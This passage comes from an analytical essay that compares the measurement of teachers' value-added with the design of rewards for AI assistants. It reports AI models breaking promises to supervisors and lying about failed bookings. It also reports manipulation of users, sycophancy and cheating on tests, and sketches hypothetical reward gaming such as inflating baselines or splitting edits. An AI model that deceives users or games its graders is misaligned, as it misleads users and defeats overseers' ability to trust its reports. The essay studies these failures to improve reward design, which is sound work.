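They also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

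The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports larger gaps in two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, which gives some reason to trust the method. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. But the growth during o3's training was clear on only two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the others. The o3 experiment also involved automated graders, so it isn't direct evidence about a model trained on kept edits or hearts. It does suggest that more training of this kind can make a model more sensitive to whatever a grader rewards, including the grader's mistakes.

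### Cheats that users notice, and cheats they don't

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to catch, but this depends on the reward capturing what users want. Composer's reward did not meet that condition when the model issued broken commands. These commands may well have annoyed programmers, but the annoyance could not affect the reward while Cursor discarded those examples.

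The ChatGPT episode supports part of the argument. Vocal users exposed the flattery within days by complaining publicly, but user ratings and return visits in OpenAI's tests had favoured the update.

Users can't lower their ratings for failures they don't discover. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation in which models trained on user ratings learned to lie about failed bookings, and to manipulate susceptible users even when these made up only 2 percent of users.

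As a rough calculation, suppose 30 percent of users approve when an assistant admits that a booking failed. When it falsely reports success, suppose 90 percent of users approve if they don't find out before rating it, and none approve if they do. Some will find out too late, such as a traveller who discovers the lie at the airport after giving her rating. If a share d of users find out in time, lying has an approval rate of 0.9 × (1 − d), so honesty earns more approval only if d is more than two thirds.

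Users can see flattery but may not regard it as a fault. Platformer describes a study in which users gave higher ratings to chatbots that endorsed their behaviour, trusted them more, and said they were more likely to ask them for advice again. Sycophancy has also continued since the 2025 update. Willison quotes an Anthropic finding, noted in May 2026, that its model was sycophantic in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships. That finding doesn't show whether user ratings were the cause.

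An average can also miss serious harm to a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused those signs. But if a new version harmed all of these users and they all rated it badly, average approval would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Some might rate it highly because it agreed with them.

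The harm may fall on other people, who never give a rating. If a programmer keeps an edit with a security hole, the edit counts as a success in the reward, though her customers may lose their data. Cursor's argument therefore applies best to faults that the user notices, dislikes and reports before the developer calculates the reward.

### Lowering the baseline

Hospitals can raise their expected deaths by recording more illnesses. An AI system could similarly lower its own baseline if that baseline depended on anything it can influence. Suppose a developer expects users to keep 80 percent of edits on easy tasks and 50 percent on hard ones, and judges difficulty by how many files the assistant opens. By opening extra files, the assistant could make an easy task look hard and raise its adjusted score by 30 percentage points without improving the edit.

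The policy-gradient algebra shows how strong this incentive is. A baseline b(x) that depends only on the context drops out of the average update. If it also depends on the output y, it stays in:

E[(R − b(x, y)) ∇log π(y|x)] = ∇E[R] − ∇E[b(x, y)]

If an assistant's reward is the actual outcome minus the predicted outcome, and the assistant can influence the prediction, training favours lowering the prediction by one point as strongly as raising the outcome by one point. The developer can prevent this by making the prediction before the assistant acts. The prediction then can't depend on the number of files the assistant opens, the length of the conversation or the assistant's own estimate of the difficulty.

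An assistant's effects on its user can still carry over to later tasks. Suppose a programmer completes 60 percent of her tasks unaided and 80 percent with an assistant, so the assistant adds 20 points. After a year of relying on it, she completes 50 percent unaided and 75 percent with help. She now does worse either way, but the assistant appears to add 25 points. If the assistant instead taught her to manage alone, its measured contribution would shrink, much as a school's good results in fourth grade raise its fifth-grade target.

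Whether training encourages a model to lower users' later baselines depends on the period the reward covers. If each edit is rewarded separately, lowering next month's baseline doesn't increase the model's reward. Rewarding the sum of a user's residuals over many months could encourage it, as could choosing between model versions by that total. Measuring users' unaided ability before they start using the assistant would remove the incentive, but the measurement would become less accurate as their work changed. Comparing them with similar people randomly assigned to go without the assistant would avoid both problems, but would require withholding the product from some users.

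No documented case shows an AI system manipulating its baseline in either way. That is only mildly reassuring, because companies seldom publish their baselines and may not use one that a model could influence. OpenAI has found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes, but this correlation isn't evidence that training rewards led the model to make anyone dependent.

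### Many more trials, and a record of each

A teacher has perhaps 25 pupils a year and may never come across a particular loophole. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, so something it does once in a million requests will happen about 400 times a day, and training will make that behaviour more common if it increases the reward. The model doesn't need to understand that it has found a loophole. Once the developer releases the new version, every user gets the same behaviour.

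Teachers also have professional standards. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least about one in twenty Chicago classrooms, and many other teachers who had the opportunity presumably held back out of conscience. A model has comparable restraints only if its developer trains it to have them, and the o3 versions that broke their promises had received no safety training. Instructions alone may not be enough, since El and Zou's models were told to be truthful.

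On the other hand, a developer can log everything a model does, find out when a behaviour began, recalculate old rewards under a corrected rule and restore an earlier version of the model. Cursor can release a corrected Composer within hours, whereas Medicare kept its narrow definition of pneumonia for years after readmission penalties began.

Developers can't always tell from logs why a model behaved as it did. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, which found signs that the model was representing a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. They also warn that penalising a bad behaviour may teach a model only that this grader penalises it. A developer who closes a loophole should therefore test the model again on something the corrected reward doesn't measure,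 without any sign to the model that it is being graded.

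## Does a short-run outcome stand for what matters?

A teacher can raise this year's test scores without cheating and still not improve her pupils' later lives. Similarly, users can keep a coding assistant's edits and regret it months later. Random assignment and larger samples establish only whether the teacher or assistant caused the recorded outcome. Judging whether that outcome was worth causing requires measuring later ones, and researchers have followed pupils for much longer than developers have followed users.

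### Test scores and adult lives

*Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013) linked the school records of about a million pupils to federal tax records. It compared how the pupils of higher- and lower-rated teachers fared as adults, adjusting for earlier scores and the other usual controls. The table shows the estimated effect of having a teacher one standard deviation better for one year between fourth and eighth grade.

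| Outcome | Effect | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Attending college at 20 | +0.82 percentage points | +2.2% |
| Annual earnings at 28 | +$350 | +1.65% |
| Having a child as a teenager (women) | −0.61 percentage points | −4.6% |

Also controlling for parents' characteristics lowers the earnings effect to 1.34 percent. If that percentage held for a whole career, it would be worth about $39,000 per pupil, or $7,000 when discounted to age 12.

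The timing of a measurement can reverse the result. In their first years after school, pupils of better teachers earned significantly less than others, because more of them were at college. They began to earn more at 23, and the gap was still growing at 28. A study that ended at 20 would therefore have made good teachers appear to lower their pupils' earnings.

Chetty and colleagues also repeated their staff-turnover comparison with adult outcomes. They estimated an effect on college attendance of 0.86 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 0.4 to 1.3. The range for earnings was −$581 to +$665, too wide to be useful. Two methods therefore support the college result, but the earnings result depends on the controls capturing every relevant difference between pupils, which the team calls a very strong assumption.

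### Gains that fade and come back

A teacher who is one standard deviation better raises her pupils' scores by about 0.13 of a standard deviation by the end of their year with her. Chetty and colleagues found that only about a quarter of this gain remains after three or four years. Yet the effect on earnings is close to what the original gain predicts. Among pupils with similar backgrounds and earlier results, a score one standard deviation higher goes with earnings 12 percent higher, so the original gain predicts an increase in earnings of about 1.6 percent (0.13 × 12 percent), and the faded gain only about 0.4 percent.

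Both findings can be true if a good teacher changes something that later tests don't measure. Suppose she teaches fractions well and also persuades a few pupils that they could go to college. The next year other pupils catch up on fractions, so her pupils' lead in mathematics shrinks, but the ambition lasts and affects their earnings at 28. Studies of preschool programmes have also found effects that fade and later return. Chetty and colleagues don't identify what causes the long-run effect, though, and the gap between 0.4 and 1.3 percent could also mean that the long-run estimate is too high.

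### Are the long-run effects really the teachers'?

Rothstein argues that controls good enough for test scores may not be good enough for adult outcomes. Family background strongly affects who goes to college but has much less effect on one year's progress in mathematics. In North Carolina, schools with higher-rated teachers also have fewer pupils from poor families. So even if teachers' scores have little forecast bias for test results, the link between those scores and college attendance could partly reflect the influence of pupils' families.

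Rothstein's North Carolina data don't include adult earnings, so he used high-school results and pupils' plans. With the original study's method, a teacher whose value-added was one standard deviation higher raised the share of pupils planning to attend college by 0.60 percentage points. Controlling for the characteristics of teachers' classes reduced this to 0.41, and further controls reduced it to 0.36. In the comparison based on staff turnover, controlling for pupils' earlier scores lowered the effect from 0.61 to 0.41, and neither this effect nor those on his other four outcomes were significantly different from zero. Rothstein concludes that value-added is less informative about long-run effects than the original study implied, and perhaps not informative at all.

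Chetty and colleagues reply that such controls can remove part of teachers' real effect, just as a single line fitted through two teachers' classes absorbs part of the better teacher's effect. In simulated data where the true effect was $100, Rothstein's method estimated $75. The simulation shows that his method can understate the effect, but the North Carolina estimates would also fall if families were responsible. Chetty and colleagues also note that his turnover estimates are too imprecise to rule out either zero effect or an effect as large as New York's.

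Teachers probably do affect college attendance, though the effect may be a third smaller than first reported. It is much less certain that they raise earnings by as much as 1.3 percent.

For anyone designing a reward, Rothstein's more important point is that the long-run estimate describes what a high score predicts when nobody has interfered with it. A programme to raise teachers' scores therefore might not raise their pupils' earnings. Chetty and colleagues left out teachers with the top 1 percent of scores because their classes often showed the same short-lived gains that had exposed cheating in Chicago. These teachers had very little effect on their pupils' adult lives, and including them lowers the long-run estimates by 10 to 30 percent. Training a model to maximise a score pushes it towards that end of the scale.

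### What test scores miss

Some teachers do little for test scores but get pupils to attend, behave and finish their work. Kirabo Jackson's *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2016) estimates a second kind of value-added from absences, suspensions, course grades and whether pupils moved up a grade on time. The data cover about 574,000 ninth-graders at 872 North Carolina high schools, according to Education Next's *The Full Measure of a Teacher*. Adding this measure to test-score value-added more than doubled the share of teachers' long-run effects that Jackson could predict.

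In *How to Measure a Teacher*, Backes, Cowan and colleagues collect comparable results from other places and add their own from Massachusetts. The last two columns show how many percentage points a teacher one standard deviation better on each score adds to the share of pupils who finish high school.

| Pupils | Correlation between the two scores | Test-score value-added | Behaviour value-added |
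|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, grade 9 (Jackson) | 0.15 | +0.1 | +1.5 |
| North Carolina, grades 4–8 | 0.06 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| A California district, grades 7–11 (unexcused absences only) | 0.08 to 0.12 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| One large district, grades 3–5 | 0.21 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| Massachusetts, grades 7, 8 and 10 | 0.10 | 0.0 | +0.5 |

Noise explains part of the weak correlation. If each score had a reliability of 0.5 and their errors were independent, a measured correlation of 0.15 would imply a true correlation of 0.30, which is still low. The sorting of students to teachers is an unlikely explanation. *Teacher Effects on Complex Cognitive Skills and Social-Emotional Competencies* (Kraft, 2019) compared teachers' value-added on state tests with their effects on open-ended problems, perseverance and effort, and found similarly weak relationships when schools had assigned classes to teachers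 at random.

Which score is the better predictor depends on the outcome. In Massachusetts, behaviour value-added had a larger effect than test-score value-added on whether pupils went to college at all (1.1 points compared with 0.2), but a smaller effect on whether they went to a selective college (0.1 points compared with 0.4). The causal evidence is also weaker for behaviour. When Backes and colleagues used staff turnover to check the effect of behaviour value-added on college attendance, they got 0.47 points with a standard error of 0.71, which is too imprecise to support or contradict the 1.1-point estimate.

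If a school rewarded teachers for their pupils' behaviour and grades, a teacher could raise her score by not reporting misconduct and by marking generously. Petek and Pope (2023), in *The Multidimensional Impact of Teachers on Students*, studied more than a million pupils in Los Angeles. According to their 2017 working paper, they measured grades, absences and suspensions in the year after a pupil left the teacher's class, when other teachers did the marking and reporting. This adds noise from the next teacher but prevents the teacher being evaluated from setting her own score.

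They then simulated replacing the lowest-rated 5 percent of teachers with average ones. Ranking teachers by both scores, weighted equally, instead of by test scores alone improved the effects on dropping out, absences, suspensions and several other high-school outcomes by at least half, with little or no loss in test scores. Similarly, a developer could record whether a colleague later has to rewrite an edit, as well as whether the user accepted it.

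### Rating advice after seeing its result

A user who rates an answer immediately doesn't yet know how things will turn out, so she is partly rating a prediction. The model can influence that prediction, which is one way sycophancy can arise. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the system shows the evaluator a plausible consequence of following the advice before asking for a rating.

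The main experiment used a shopping assistant and simulated customers. A customer might want a television with a particular feature, and the assistant might know that the cheaper set lacks it or not know whether it does. With immediate ratings, the customer scored the conversation before learning whether the chosen product met the need, so a confident answer earned a good rating whether or not it was true. With hindsight ratings, the customer learned this before scoring.

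Training an assistant on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied in the moment but left them with worse purchases. Purchases improved when the assistant was trained on hindsight ratings, and people who tried both assistants in a follow-up study also did better with the hindsight-trained one. Liang and colleagues found similar results for restaurant recommendations and advice on courses.

A simulated consequence arrives in seconds, whereas a real one may take months, but the simulation can include only information available to the simulator. Some of that information is easy to look up, such as whether a television has a certain feature. But if neither the assistant nor the simulator detects a security hole in a piece of code, the simulated future will contain no break-in, and the evaluator will approve the code with more confidence than it had before the simulation.

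### Developers who felt faster

Users can also misjudge how much AI helped them, even after using it. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools. Afterwards, the programmers estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20 percent, but AI had actually increased it by 19 percent, with a plausible range from 2 to 39 percent.

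A developer who had rewarded the tools for how much time users thought the tools saved them would have rewarded a slowdown. Users' approval doesn't measure speed, but it still has some value, because people may reasonably prefer work that is slower but less tiring.

The slowdown is out of date. METR began a second experiment later in 2025, and in February 2026 it reported that programmers from the original trial were taking about 18 percent less time with AI, with a range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited programmers took 4 percent less time, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR considered these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers refused to take part without AI or held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. It judged that AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before. The missing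 tasks distort the comparison much as missing failures distort a usage log, except that the missing cases here are those in which AI would have helped most.

### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

Someone who can't wait for the late outcome can try to predict it. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one forecast. Let S stand for the early measures, X for what was known beforehand and Y for the late outcome. Older records that contain all three give the index, and a new experiment needs only S and X:

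index = E[Y | S, X]

estimated long-run effect = average index with the new version − average index with the old one

Suppose a coding assistant's old records show that

chance of renewing after a year = 0.20 + 0.30 × share of edits kept + 0.40 if still active after four weeks

In an A/B test, users of the old version keep 60 percent of edits, and 50 percent of these users are still active after four weeks, so their predicted renewal rate is 58 percent. Users of the new version keep 70 percent of edits, and 48 percent of them are still active, so their predicted renewal rate is 60.2 percent. The index is 2.2 points higher for the new version, and this result is available eleven months before anyone renews.

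The method assumes that once S and X are known, knowing which version a user had would not help predict Y. This means that any effect of the version on renewals must show up in the early measures. If the new version also leaves faults that cut renewals by 5 points without affecting the first month, its true renewal rate is 55.2 percent, lower than the old version's. The relationship between S and Y must also be the same for the new users as in the old records.

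Athey and colleagues tested the index on nine years of employment records from a job-training programme in California. Data from the first year and a half were enough to estimate the nine-year effect, with standard errors 35 percent smaller than those from the full records. The index is less noisy because it excludes later events unrelated to the programme. But the smaller standard error doesn't account for any bias that arises if an assumption behind the index is false.

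Using several measures makes the assumption more plausible, especially when they capture different things, as test scores and attendance do. It also allows unequal weights, which can reflect differences that a plain average would miss. Chetty and colleagues found that when elementary teachers raise English scores, the quality of the colleges their pupils later attend improves 2.3 times as much as when they raise mathematics scores by the same amount.

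The index is much more likely to mislead when it is used as a reward. In the old records, the share of edits users kept predicted renewal because users kept more edits when the edits were useful. A model trained on the index might learn to split its work into dozens of trivial changes, which users rarely reject. If this raised the share kept by 20 points, the index would rise by 6 points while renewals stayed the same. Similarly, the top 1 percent of teachers in New York raised their classes' scores without producing the benefits that usually accompany higher scores.

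Refitting the index on new records would eventually correct the weight on kept edits, but only after a year of renewal data. Adding more early measures covers some of what the index misses, but also gives the model more measures to inflate. A developer can at least leave one good predictor of renewal out of the reward and check whether it rises with the index.

### What waiting costs

Even when someone is willing to wait for late outcomes, effects on them are harder to estimate precisely. In the study of staff turnover, the effect of teachers on test scores was 34 times its standard error, while the effect on college attendance was only 3.8 times. The gap arose partly because only the older pupils had reached college age, and partly because college attendance depends on much more than one teacher.

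A school that waits for better evidence also leaves weak teachers in place. Chetty and colleagues estimate that waiting for a fourth year of test scores before replacing the lowest-rated 5 percent of teachers would raise the gain by only about $4,000 per class. Meanwhile, the school would forgo the gain of roughly $270,000 it could get by acting on three years of scores. Waiting for the pupils' actual earnings would be far worse, because earnings at 28 arrive about 16 years after the average pupil in the study was in the teacher's class, and the typical teacher stays in the district for about ten.

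AI developers face both problems on a shorter timescale. Suppose a new version raises the share of edits that users keep from 50 to 52 percent, and the share of users who renew a year later from 50 to 50.2 percent. The effect on renewals is a tenth as large, so detecting it with the same confidence takes 100 times as many users. If the developer releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, a user who renews after a year may have used more than a thousand versions, and the developer can't credit her decision to any one of them.

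A developer can still use the renewal to help judge the reward that those versions were trained on. It could randomly divide users into two groups for a year and serve each group a succession of models trained on a different reward, such as immediate acceptance of the code or its survival for a month. Each model would be replaced too soon to be judged separately, but the developer could compare the two rewards by comparing renewals between the groups. That comparison would remain useful because a developer is likely to keep using a reward long after replacing the models it trained.
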